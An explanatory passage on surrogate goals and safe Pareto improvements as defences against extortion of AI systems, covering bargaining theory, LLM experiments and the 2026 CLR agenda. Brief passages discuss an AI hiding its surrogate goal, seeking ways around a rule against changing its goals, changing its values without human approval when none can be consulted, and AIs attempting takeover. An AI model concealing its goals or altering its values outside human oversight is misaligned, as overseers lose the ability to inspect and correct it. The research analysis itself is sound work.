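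Bob could also discourage Alice from pressing the button by making his AI less likely to give in to that threat. But if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, Bob has changed how his AI responds to a real threat.

A surrogate goal helps the principals only when the AI would otherwise have refused the threat. Take the AI that must either give up a future worth 100 or risk an outcome worth −9,900. If refusing leads to that outcome with probability 0.5%, the AI refuses, and the expected value for its principals is 50. Redirecting the threat raises this to 100. If the probability is 5%, the AI gives in and the principals get 0. With a surrogate goal they still get 0, and their AI has given up the future to prevent the creation of a platinum sphere. Surrogate goals therefore limit the harm from executed threats, but they don't protect the principals' resources or the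 AI's loyalty.

### What makes a good surrogate goal

The goal should not distract the AI from its work. Platinum spheres of one exact size almost never occur naturally, so an AI that hates them can usually ignore them. Baumann thinks a dormant goal would be more elegant, where the AI would mind a sphere only if someone made the sphere to carry out a threat. But the AI would then have to distinguish threats from trades, which is difficult for the reasons given earlier.

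An extorter should also be unable to threaten both goals with one act. If the surrogate goal were to prevent murders, a death threat would target both it and the woman's survival. Even when the goals are unrelated, an extorter who wants the largest threat might add the original harm to the surrogate one. Baumann suggests that the AI's aversion to a sphere should grow with its size, without limit, so that an extorter can raise the stakes by threatening a bigger sphere.

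Extorters must believe that the AI has the surrogate goal. If Alice thinks Bob's AI is only pretending to mind burnt money, she will threaten to press the button. Bob is no worse off than before, because the AI still responds to that threat as it did. But once the AI has the surrogate goal, it has a reason to hide that goal, since revealing it would invite threats. It is therefore easier to announce the change before making it.

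In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann describes another credibility problem. Observers learn what an agent values largely by watching what it does, so an AI that never spends resources on its surrogate goal gives them no evidence that it cares about that goal. The AI could spend some resources on the goal as proof, which is wasteful, or its developers could make its goals open to inspection.

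Finally, the surrogate goal should leave threats about as attractive to extorters as they were before. If it makes extortion less profitable, extorters may punish AIs for adopting it by targeting the original goal. There will be more extortion if it becomes more profitable. This balance is hard to maintain because costs change. For example, better mining might make platinum spheres cheaper. Burnt money is more stable because Bob can specify that Alice must burn as much as the button would have cost her.

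### When only the extorter knows the costs

Bob may not know what each threat would cost Alice. She might know, for instance, that pressing the button would bring her trouble with the police. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this with two payoffs that only the extorter knows: θO from carrying out the original threat and θS from carrying out the surrogate threat. She chooses the surrogate threat only if θS > θO. If p is the probability that she carries out a threat, and T is the harm the original threat would do, the surrogate goal saves the target an average of

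p × T × P(θS > θO).

The target also loses bargaining power, because the extorter uses the surrogate threat only when it is cheaper for her. To estimate this loss, Baumann treats the payment R as a Nash bargain. If talks fail, the target loses αT and the extorter loses αC, where C is her cost of carrying out the threat and α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is. Paying R leaves the target better off by αT − R and the extorter better off by αC + R. The product of these gains is greatest when

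R = α(T − C)/2.

With a fully credible threat, Bob would pay Alice $4,750, the same as under the CoCo value. If a surrogate threat cost her $300 instead of $500, he would pay $4,850. He therefore pays α/2 dollars more for each dollar the surrogate threat saves her. His expected loss is α/2 times the average of θS − θO, counting negative differences as zero.

Baumann works through a case in which both payoffs are normally distributed with the same spread. The table shows this case in dollars, with a standard deviation of $100 for each payoff, p = 10%, T = $10,000 and α = 1. The discount is how much less the surrogate threat costs Alice on average. Amounts are rounded to the nearest $10.

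| Average discount | Chance that Alice chooses the surrogate threat | Harm Bob avoids | Extra amount Bob pays | Net benefit to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $500 | $30 | $470 |
| $100 | 76% | $760 | $60 | $700 |
| $200 | 92% | $920 | $100 | $820 |
| $300 | 98% | $980 | $150 | $830 |
| $400 | 99.8% | $1,000 | $200 | $800 |

If Bob knew Alice's costs, a tiny discount would be enough. Because he doesn't, he has to offer a larger one, and the best discount here is about $270. If the button destroyed only $1,000, a $200 discount would cost him more than it saved. Baumann concedes that the right fallback for the bargain is debatable, so the general trade-off matters more than the exact figures. That trade-off favours surrogate goals when the threatened harm is very large, as it would be in the worst cases of acausal extortion.

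### Changing responses without changing values

An AI only has to respond to a threat to burn money as it would to the threat it replaces. It doesn't have to hate burnt money in general. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda calls this a concession-equivalent policy. Under such a policy, the AI is as likely to meet any given demand when facing a surrogate threat as when facing an equally credible threat to its original goal that would cost the extorter k times as much to carry out. If k is just above 1, the extorter slightly prefers the surrogate threat and has almost no reason to change her demand.

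With a larger k, an extorter can be less sure that the policy is real and still choose to threaten to burn money. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob's AI might ignore such threats. If k is 1.02, she can threaten to burn $490 instead of threatening to press the $500 button, but she will do so only if she is more than 99.5% sure of the policy. If k is 2, she has to threaten to burn only $250, and being 87% sure is enough. But the higher k also makes extortion easier, because a threat is now profitable if it succeeds more than 20% of the time, compared with 33% for the button.

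Oesterheld and colleagues tried to produce this behaviour in language models, in what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. At first, some models resisted almost every threat and others gave in even to pointless ones, so the researchers adjusted the prompts until the responses varied enough to test.

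They then compared three main approaches. One was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt, and another was to fine-tune the model on examples. In the third, the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat, and responded to the translation in a fresh context that didn't mention surrogate goals. Fine-tuning and the three-step method worked about equally well, and both came much closer than the simple prompt to matching the original responses. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was threatening to burn it, this method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

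These models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are far behind current ones. The experiments also tested only how the target responds, with no extorter choosing between the two threats. They show that a model can follow something close to a concession-equivalent policy, but not that the policy would deflect threats.

### Would the AI keep its surrogate goal?

Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the Arbital page on outcomes worse than death. The AI would maximize U = V + W, where V is the true value function and W is an added term under which the worst possible event is the appearance of a particular meaningless string on a piece of paper.

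This addition would guard against accidents as well as extortion. If a cosmic ray flipped the sign of U, the AI would fill the universe with those pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. This only works if the AI rates the paper as worse than anything V could describe, whereas Baumann's sphere only has to be a slightly better target for threats than the original goal.

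Yudkowsky argues that the idea fails because the AI wouldn't want to keep W. Nobody would have a reason to produce the paper if the AI didn't mind it, so the AI could prevent the event by leaving W out of its successor's goals. Threats would then return to V. One possible repair is to choose an event that the AI can easily prevent but that would otherwise happen at least once by itself, so that dropping W would let it happen. Yudkowsky prefers the solution described earlier, which is to leave fates worse than death out of an early AI's goals. A surrogate goal is more useful for an AI that already knows what its principals dread.

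Baumann replies that the AI could have a rule against changing this goal. In the comments on his post, a critic objects that the AI would look for ways around the rule, perhaps by changing its decision theory to resist extortion, or even by ending its own existence if it feared the spheres enough. Baumann also suggests that extorters might punish an AI for dropping the goal, since dropping it would improve the AI's bargaining position at their expense.

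He thinks an updateless agent avoids the problem. It can keep its original goals and adopt a policy of taking threats against the surrogate seriously, because the policy diverts threats from what it values. Abandoning the policy would help only if extorters didn't foresee this.

### Would both sides play along?

In 2021 Vojta Kovařík formalized several objections to surrogate goals and their generalization, safe Pareto improvements. His main objection is that people who know about the arrangement have a reason to behave differently. Once refusal no longer puts anything real at risk, Bob would want his AI to refuse every time, which would cut his average loss from $610 to zero. Alice would lose $500 whenever she threatened to burn money, so she would have no reason to choose that threat over the button.

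In Kovařík's example, a merchant's caravans meet bandits, who can use real weapons or harmless ones that the caravans treat as real. The merchant decides in advance whether the caravans will give in or resist. The table lists the merchant's payoff first.

| | Real weapons | Harmless weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Caravan resists | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the caravan gives in as it did before, harmless weapons raise both payoffs from 3 to 4. But once the bandits use harmless weapons, the merchant does better by ordering the caravan to resist, and the bandits still prefer harmless weapons to real ones when it does. The only stable outcome is therefore resistance against harmless weapons, which leaves the bandits with −1 instead of the 3 they got before harmless weapons were an option.

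The consequences depend on the wider setting. If bandits who can't make a living become farmers, the merchant benefits. But if the other party were rangers who kept the forest clear of monsters, the merchant would suffer when they left. Bandits who can visibly commit first will insist on real weapons, because the caravan then gives in and they get a payoff of 3. If the two sides meet repeatedly, the bandits might accept harmless weapons but threaten to return to real ones if caravans start resisting. They might also turn down an arrangement that would benefit them, in the hope of better terms later.

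Oesterheld replied in the comments that he and Baumann already knew about this condition, and that it is not so unrealistic. An agent that immediately adopts a surrogate goal will base all its later decisions on its new goals, so it has no reason to become more stubborn. Alternatively, two people in a dispute could hire lawyers to fight a mock conflict and pay them according to its results. A client might beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would have a financial reason to ignore the plea.

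Oesterheld conceded that a client might choose a more aggressive lawyer to begin with, and Kovařík suspected that people are better at this than they realize. Developers face the same temptation when deciding how firmly an AI should resist threats. Oesterheld also accepted that someone who planned to adopt a surrogate goal in 20 years might make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train AIs.

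Another commenter argued that the caravan could act alone by treating toy guns exactly like real ones. Bandits who still preferred real guns would leave it no worse off. To prevent the merchant from exploiting the bandits, the caravan would also have to commit to resisting no more often than it would if toy guns were not an option. Kovařík agreed that the bandits could accept this commitment, but he had no idea how to make it, because a world without that option might be too different to reason about. The commenter acknowledged that such commitments are fragile in repeated play, since a single caravan that ignores a toy gun can make the bandits return to real ones.

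### When the extorter has to guess the surrogate goal

An extorter that never meets the AI must also predict its surrogate goal. The extorter might infer from general reasoning about how civilizations build AIs that many AIs dread suffering, but it would need a detailed model of a particular AI to predict that this one hates platinum spheres 42.82 cm across. If one in ten of the extorters threatening Bob's AI had such a model, his average loss would fall from $4,600 to about $4,200, not to $610.

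Credibility is less of a problem when extorters have detailed models of the AI. They can see whether it really has the goal, so the AI doesn't have to announce the goal and can't hide it. Baumann expects that faithful simulations could settle the question this way.

Other extorters might have only a rough idea of the surrogate goal. Baumann's *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (2019) considers an extorter that is unsure how vulnerable the AI is to each kind of threat. If the extorter's payoff rises in proportion to the AI's vulnerability, the surrogate goal only has to look more vulnerable on average than the AI's real goals. An extorter that likes to gamble may even prefer the more uncertain target.

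A cautious extorter is harder to redirect. In one of Baumann's examples, the payoff from threatening a target with vulnerability x is 1 − 1/x, so threatening a nearly invulnerable target is disastrous for the extorter. Suppose the extorter knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly, but its estimate for the surrogate is lognormal, with a standard deviation of σ on the logarithmic scale. The surrogate's median vulnerability must be more than e^(σ²/2) times that of the original goal. If the estimate has about a two-thirds chance of being right to within a factor of 2.7 (σ = 1), the surrogate must be at least about 1.6 times as vulnerable. If the same chance applies only to a factor of 7.4 (σ = 2), the surrogate must be at least about 7.4 times as vulnerable, and the AI loses much of its bargaining power.

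Surrogate goals may also fail to deflect threats aimed at many AIs at once. Baumann imagines that the woman's relatives also fear her death, but each family member has a different surrogate goal. A threat to kill her pressures the whole family, while a threat to make her sphere pressures only her. Similarly, if 1,000 AIs dread the same outcome, an extorter can threaten them all with one act. If each AI has its own surrogate goal, threatening those goals instead would take 1,000 acts, so the extorter may prefer the original threat.

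To avoid this, AIs with similar goals would need similar surrogate goals. If they couldn't communicate, they would have to rely on a focal point, a choice that stands out to anyone looking for one. Each AI might also be tempted to pick a rarer surrogate goal to attract fewer threats. Baumann considers having an AI adopt whatever surrogate goal it would choose after working out all the details, but an extorter that couldn't work out the same answer would go back to threatening the original goal.

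Wasted resources are a more natural focal point than platinum spheres. Any extorter with the resources to harm the AI's principals can waste those resources instead, and it can think of this without knowing much about a particular AI. One act of waste could also threaten every AI that followed the policy. But the extorter would need good reason to believe that AIs respond to waste as they do to real harm, and it could not get evidence of this from the AIs themselves.

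## What do safe Pareto improvements guarantee?

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good for everyone. Many changes to how agents bargain would achieve this on average, but finding them requires knowing how likely each side is to give in. An SPI guarantees it whatever the agents' original strategies were, so agents can adopt one without knowing how likely each side is to give in.

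Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider players who leave a game to delegates, such as human negotiators or AIs. The players trust their delegates but cannot predict them, and they are unable or unwilling to guess at probabilities. They can still change the game, by forbidding some actions or telling the delegates to value outcomes differently. Let G be the original game, G′ the changed game, and Π(G) and Π(G′) the outcomes the delegates would reach. G′ is an SPI on G if, for every player i,

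uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) with certainty.

Here uᵢ is the player's own payoff, even if its delegate pursues something else in G′. Each player must do at least as well in the new game as in the original, no matter how the delegates would have played the original. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies a related problem, in which someone chooses the game that a group of agents will play.

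### The Demand Game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country has a commission decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert or yield it. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia: army, demands | Bobbesia: army, yields | Bobbesia: no army, demands | Bobbesia: no army, yields |
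|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demands | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, yields | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, so both commissions will raise one. They then face a game of Chicken, and if both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

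Suppose the two parliaments tell their commissions not to raise armies and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each side. To the commissions, the unarmed game now has the same payoffs as the armed one. If they would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed demands, and each country gets 1. Every other outcome is worth the same as before.

If each commission independently demands the desert with probability q, each country's average payoff is 1 − 4q² in the original game and 1 in the new one. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, q is one quarter, so the change raises the average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If q is one half, the payoff rises from 0 to 1. The parliaments can agree to the change without knowing q.

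The argument needs two assumptions about the delegates. First, they never choose a strictly dominated action (one that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does), and removing such actions doesn't affect how they play. Second, they play isomorphic games the same way. Two games are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of the actions and the scale on which each player's payoffs are measured.

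Oesterheld and Conitzer show informally that delegates could satisfy both assumptions. Each delegate could have a book with one page for every type of game, where each page recommends an action. The delegate would cross out the dominated actions, find the page for the game that remains, and do what it recommends. Real delegates might not be so consistent. People often settle on an option because its name or context makes it stand out, and a commission might be bolder when no soldiers are involved. The assumption about dominated actions also becomes implausible if the delegates can make their own commitments. This restriction is awkward for AIs, because an updateless delegate acts much as if it had made commitments in advance.

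### What the theorems establish

Each parliament's instruction has to depend on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could keep its army and get 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore use program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it chooses an action. They prove that every SPI is the result of some equilibrium of such a game, as long as the original game gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

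In the Demand Game, each country can submit a program that plays the unarmed game if the other program is analogous, and otherwise raises an army and demands the desert. A country that submits anything else faces an armed demand and can get at most 0, so it has no reason to deviate if it expects 0.75 or more from the original game. This equilibrium itself contains a threat, because a country that declines the SPI may end up at war.

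The theorem doesn't show that the players will reach this equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an older result by Moshe Tennenholtz, which implies that the Demand Game also has a program equilibrium in which Bobbesia always yields. Deciding whether a game has an SPI that follows from the two assumptions is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The problem becomes much easier if the delegates can play with meaningless tokens that the players then translate into real outcomes.

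Some changes that would benefit both players on average are not SPIs. Suppose the delegates always reach one of two outcomes with equal probability, each worth 4 to a different player and 0 to the other. Both players would do better on average with an outcome worth 3 to each, but switching to it is not safe, because whoever would have received 4 now gets 3. For the same reason, surrogate goals don't protect resources that the target would have conceded, since letting the target keep them would leave the extorter worse off.

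### When only one side makes the change

A target of extortion may be unable to arrange anything with the extorter, so SPIs that require only one player to change are especially relevant. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which two robots share a resource and each chooses between two projects. Robot 1 can also steal the resource, and Robot 2 can tightly control access to it. By default, Robot 1 steals and Robot 2 imposes tight control, which makes both robots less productive.

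Robot 1's owner forbids it to steal but tells it to value the four combinations of projects as it did before. Robot 2 no longer needs to control access tightly, so it allows free access. The table lists the payoff of Robot 1's owner first.

| Robot 1's project | Robot 2's project | Payoffs with theft and tight control | Payoffs with no theft and free access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
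| 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Robot 2's payoffs are each 1 higher than before, so its choice between projects has the same structure. If the robots choose the projects they would have chosen by default, both owners gain in every row.

If the owner of Robot 1 committed it to honest work on project 2, Robot 2 would do best to join it, and the owner would be sure of a payoff of 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the other player might not go along with this, because it may be committed to resisting tactics that leave it worse off or may want a reputation for resisting coercion. The other player has neither reason to resist an SPI.

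### Renegotiation programs

The safe Pareto improvement in the Demand Game changes what the delegates are trying to achieve. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) instead leaves the original strategies as they are and adds a step that applies only if those strategies clash. Each player submits the program that looks best given its probabilistic beliefs about the others, though those beliefs may be wrong.

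In their example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting between their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Suppose each principal thinks the other's program will probably give in to a program that always insists on its principal's favourite slot. Both then submit programs that insist, so the assistants choose different slots and the principals don't meet.

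A renegotiation program contains such a program as its default and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. It applies a rule that replaces this outcome with one at least as good for both players, and checks whether the other program's rule gives the same replacement.
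4. If the replacements match, it plays its part in the new outcome. Otherwise, it does what its default would have done.

The assistants could use a rule that replaces every clash with slot 3. Similarly, two countries about to fight over territory could replace the war with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war.

The new outcome can still be bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and each still attempts a takeover, but without the device.

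DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player would choose to offer renegotiation if it is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so. This means that any program that doesn't end up renegotiating with the player's program must treat it exactly as it would have treated the player's default program. The offer then makes no difference against those programs, and the result against programs that do renegotiate is at least as good as it would have been without the offer, so the player never loses by making it. The proof also assumes that the player favours renegotiation when it expects to do equally well either way.

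### Which improvement, and how much protection?

The players may still disagree about which replacement to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer add an action to the Demand Game that would let Aliceland annex the desert peacefully whenever both sides make unarmed demands. Aliceland prefers the SPI that uses this action, and Bobbesia prefers the original one. If each insists on its preferred SPI, they are bargaining again, and war is the default if they fail to agree. A player can avoid this by accepting whichever SPI the other proposes, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. In games like this one, any such SPI removes the war, so even the player who accepts the other's proposal benefits.

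DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a less submissive solution. Each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead of a clash, and a shared rule selects an efficient outcome from those in both sets. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. The players have no reason to fight over the selection rule, because they can adjust their sets to get the same result under any rule.

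This method can provably guarantee each player at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. The combination of these payoffs is called the Pareto meet minimum. To reach it, each player adds outcomes to its set that bring both players up to this minimum. The added outcomes give the other player no more than it would otherwise have received, unless that was below the minimum, so the other player can't get a better deal by holding out for them. Each player must also choose which outcomes to add based on the other's program, because the additions might otherwise displace a better outcome that a generous counterpart would have accepted.

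The table applies this bound to cases from earlier sections, assuming that the parties can also agree on lotteries between outcomes.

| Case | Worst payoff without renegotiation | Payoff the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting, either principal | 0 | 1 |
| The earlier game of Chicken, either driver | −10 | 1 |
| Bob, if Alice can demand only $1,000 | −$10,000 | −$1,000 |
| Bob, if Alice can demand any amount | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
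| AI told to change its goals | −9,900 | 0 |

A target is thus never worse off than if it had conceded everything the extorter could demand. This guarantee is valuable when the threatened harm is much worse than any possible concession. But Bob gets no protection if Alice can demand all his money, since the worst efficient outcome for him is handing over the $10,000 that the button would have destroyed. For the principals of the AI that was told to change its goals, the bound rules out the outcome they dread most, but they may still lose the whole future.

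Further rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe players who must make some improvement in every round. Each expects the other to concede almost everything by the end, so both make tiny offers and finish barely above the minimum.

The proof also needs an assumption about how counterparts respond to the added outcomes. The Center on Long-Term Risk now thinks the algorithm needs reworking. The current version offers the fallback to any counterpart that uses this kind of program, however hard it bargains, so counterparts risk little by becoming more aggressive. Withdrawing the offer from those that do seems like a simple fix, but the Center has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

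### Better than the default, but not than every alternative

Oesterheld has identified a gap in the justification for SPIs, and the Center on Long-Term Risk restates this gap in its agenda. An SPI on the original game is better for everyone than delegating that game in the ordinary way, but it may not be better than all the players' other options.

Suppose Aliceland expects 0.75 from the original Demand Game and 1 from the SPI. If it thinks Bobbesia would yield to a public commitment to send the army, it expects 2 from making that commitment. Bobbesia may think the same about Aliceland, and if both commit, each gets −3. The SPI is safe compared with delegation, but that safety doesn't give either country a reason to prefer the SPI to a commitment race.

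One response is to look for a change that improves on any strategy the players might have used. Renegotiation programs are meant to provide one. A country that wants to commit to an armed demand can make that commitment its default and add an offer to renegotiate if the countries' demands clash. Oesterheld also discusses having an agent adopt a surrogate goal first and only then decide whether to make other commitments. The agent would then compare having the goal with not having it, rather than with an aggressive strategy it might have adopted instead.

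### Does the safety net encourage higher demands?

If a clash becomes less harmful, players have a reason to demand more. Kovařík's merchant did so when he told his caravans to resist harmless weapons, and the Demand Game shows why. Suppose Bobbesia's commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. Without the SPI, Aliceland gets 0.75 on average whether its own commission is moderate or always makes a demand. With the SPI, Aliceland gets 1 from a moderate commission and 1.75 from one that always makes a demand, so it has a clear reason to appoint the second kind. If it does, Bobbesia gets 0.25, compared with 0.75 without the SPI.

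Bobbesia may therefore want some assurance before it takes part. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two conditions it might impose, and treats both definitions as provisional:

- **Participation independence:** the agent's demands are the same as if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the agent's demands are the same as if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart would not take part.

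Aliceland's hawks could satisfy participation independence by making the same demand whether or not Bobbesia joins. Once the hawks are in office, Bobbesia does better by joining, since its commission would average −0.75 against them with armies and 0.25 without armies. But if Aliceland appointed the hawks only because it expected Bobbesia to take part, it violates foreknowledge independence. Participation independence ensures that joining doesn't weaken a counterpart's position, and foreknowledge independence also rules out demands that rose because the agent expected an SPI to be available.

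An agent that violates foreknowledge independence can hurt itself too. Suppose an AI would normally demand 50% of a resource but demands 60% because it expects an SPI to make any conflict less harmful. If it then meets an AI that demands 50% and doesn't use SPIs, they end up in a real conflict, which it would have avoided by demanding 50%.

In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, participation independence holds automatically, because the players choose their programs independently and neither player's default depends on whether the other will renegotiate. Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. If it is, an AI may need to have its surrogate goal before anyone decides how firmly it should bargain.

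### The 2026 agenda and the risk of lock-out

The Center on Long-Term Risk published its agenda on 20 April 2026 and plans three lines of work. First, it will test whether current models favour commitments that would rule out SPIs. Second, it will study what might stop later AIs from using SPIs, and write a case that AI companies can act on with little effort for preserving the option. Third, it plans to prepare for AIs to do much of this research, starting with a benchmark of which tasks they can do reliably. It has found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, though useful for some tasks.

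The main worry is lock-out, in which early decisions by AIs or developers prevent later AIs from using SPIs. Such decisions could remove the incentive to use SPIs, for instance by making other parties expect higher demands, or remove the ability to use them. The agenda's example of removing the ability is a rule against an AI changing its values without human approval. Developers might adopt this rule to prevent misalignment, but if a war between AIs killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any humans.

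Such an exception would need careful wording in an AI exposed to acausal extortion. In Arbital's example, the extorter wants the AI to secretly rewrite its goals, and a strict ban on value change would block that concession. If the AI were allowed to make any change it judged to be a surrogate goal when it had nobody to ask, its protection would depend on how well it judged this under threat. A concession-equivalent policy avoids part of this problem because it doesn't change the AI's values.

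Hasty commitments could also cause lock-out. Two AIs might each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either could verify what the other had done. Each could instead promise to withdraw its demand if the other's was incompatible, but it may fear that the other would exploit this promise. The Center acknowledges that advice to delay commitments might also delay the ones an SPI needs.

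A commenter on the agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work out SPIs for themselves. DiGiovanni, who wrote the agenda, agreed that they will probably use SPIs by default. But he worries that AIs or people may close off the option by mistake before anyone has thought it through, and that AIs may become more capable in general without reasoning carefully about unfamiliar forms of bargaining. Because the stakes are so large, he thinks even a modest increase in the chance that AIs use SPIs is worthwhile. This reply is persuasive only if early mistakes are hard to undo. A later AI that could revise its predecessors' commitments would need little help, but other agents might then have less reason to believe its commitments.

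### What if the agents cannot read each other's programs?

These results depend on more transparency than acausal extortion offers. The commissions in the Demand Game disarm only because each can see the other's instructions. Suppose instead that two AIs must choose for the countries without any contact. Going unarmed is worth 1 on average if the other side does the same and −5 if it doesn't. If the other side goes unarmed with probability r, the expected payoff of going unarmed is 6r − 5.

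A CDT agent would keep its army whatever r was, because having an army is better whether or not the other side has one. An agent that thinks its choice is linked to the other side's might compare its expected payoff from disarming, 6r − 5, with the 0.75 it expects if both stay armed, in which case it should disarm only if r is above about 96%. Even then, disarming is no longer a *safe* improvement, because the agent does much worse if it has misjudged the other side.

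Less demanding forms of verification don't solve this problem. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs based on promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to take certain actions, so players don't need to read each other's code. But agents that never interact can't make such promises to each other or observe whether they were kept.

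Renegotiation also becomes riskier, because a program has to know whether its counterpart renegotiates and what their defaults would do together. In the scheduling example, an assistant that moves to slot 3 because it wrongly expects a clash may give up a meeting worth 3. Very accurate simulations might replace access to source code, but DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that all programs finish running when they read one another, and two agents that each try to simulate the other in full may never finish.

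Their assumptions about incentives are also harder to defend when the players have no contact. They assume that all players know each other's payoffs, but an AI could hardly know a distant extorter's payoffs. They also assume that the players choose their programs independently, whereas an acausal threat works only if the extorter's policy depends on its model of the target. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work in which the core argument seems to hold without the independence assumption, but it still has to check this.

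The assumption that nobody will punish an offer to renegotiate may be the weakest. It is plausible when a counterpart can see exactly how the offer works, including that bargaining harder would forfeit it. The Center acknowledges that agents might instead set their demands using coarse information, such as whether a counterpart uses SPIs at all. Most distant extorters would probably have only coarse information about a particular AI. If they expect AIs that use SPIs to be easier to extort, they may demand more from all of them.

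An SPI that the target can adopt alone, such as a policy of treating threats to waste resources like threats of real harm, carries over better. The danger is that the AI becomes too confident that extorters have noticed the policy. For example, the AI that must either give up a future worth 100 or risk an outcome worth −9,900 would ordinarily concede if refusing had a 5% chance of triggering the threat. If it becomes more than 80% sure that the extorter would only waste resources, refusing looks better. But if the extorter would carry out the harmful threat, refusing has an expected value of −400 for the AI's principals, compared with 0 for conceding.

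Participation independence would require this AI to keep conceding as though the extorter had ignored its policy. The extorter would also have to believe that the AI will do this, even though the AI has good reason to think the threat is now harmless.

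## Do such threats have any practical grip?

Yudkowsky and Soares, whose decision theory helps explain how acausal threats could work, both think such threats do not work on humans. Much of the public argument is about Roko's basilisk, the 2010 post in which a future AI extorts people alive today. Some reasons for dismissing it depend on human limits, while others would also apply to a superintelligence.

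### The 2010 argument and its reception

According to *Roko's basilisk*, a page on LessWrong's wiki, Roko considered an AI that acts on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for a way of pursuing human goals that leaves room for moral progress. Such an AI would do so much good that it would want to exist as soon as possible. Roko suggested that it might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw this would give more, making a good outcome more likely. He thought the AI would single out people who had considered his argument, because they could better model its reasoning.

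Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. Many later accounts got this backwards and described his argument as an appeal for donations.

The argument relies on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's precursor to FDT. An AI that used this theory might punish people for choices they had already made, if those people had modelled the AI accurately.

Most commenters rejected the argument. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, replied angrily, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. The ban made the idea famous, and outsiders took it as a sign that the forum's users believed Roko. Yudkowsky later explained that he had thought Roko's scenario obviously wrong but had worried that some variant might work, and that he saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it.

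In his angry reply, he also argued that an extorter has a motive to act only if its targets think about it in enough detail. As a defence, he said people should avoid such thinking and ignore every acausal threat, while still accepting acausal trades. He admitted that he could not yet prove that this policy works. According to LessWrong, no one has formally shown that an agent following any theory in this family would give in to blackmail either, or worked out what an equilibrium free of blackmail would be.

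The idea has frightened some readers. Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, reports that the forum's moderators hear from a worried new user about once a month. Raemon advises these readers against trying to resolve the worry by studying the subject further, because more explanation rarely satisfies them and tends to feed the anxiety. Raemon thinks that finding another interest, sleeping and exercising enough, and talking to a friend or therapist are more likely to help. Raemon offers this advice as a first guess, but also knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and are not worried about extortion.

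### What the target would have to know

In a 2014 Reddit comment, Yudkowsky argues that the basilisk fails because nobody on Earth, himself included, knows enough to become a target of this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. He draws on the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation requires each side to know enough about the other to be sure that it will reciprocate. He also raises the more obvious objection that punishing people for past choices uses up resources and cannot change what they did. He does not rest his case on this objection, because it resembles the argument that rational agents always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which he rejects.

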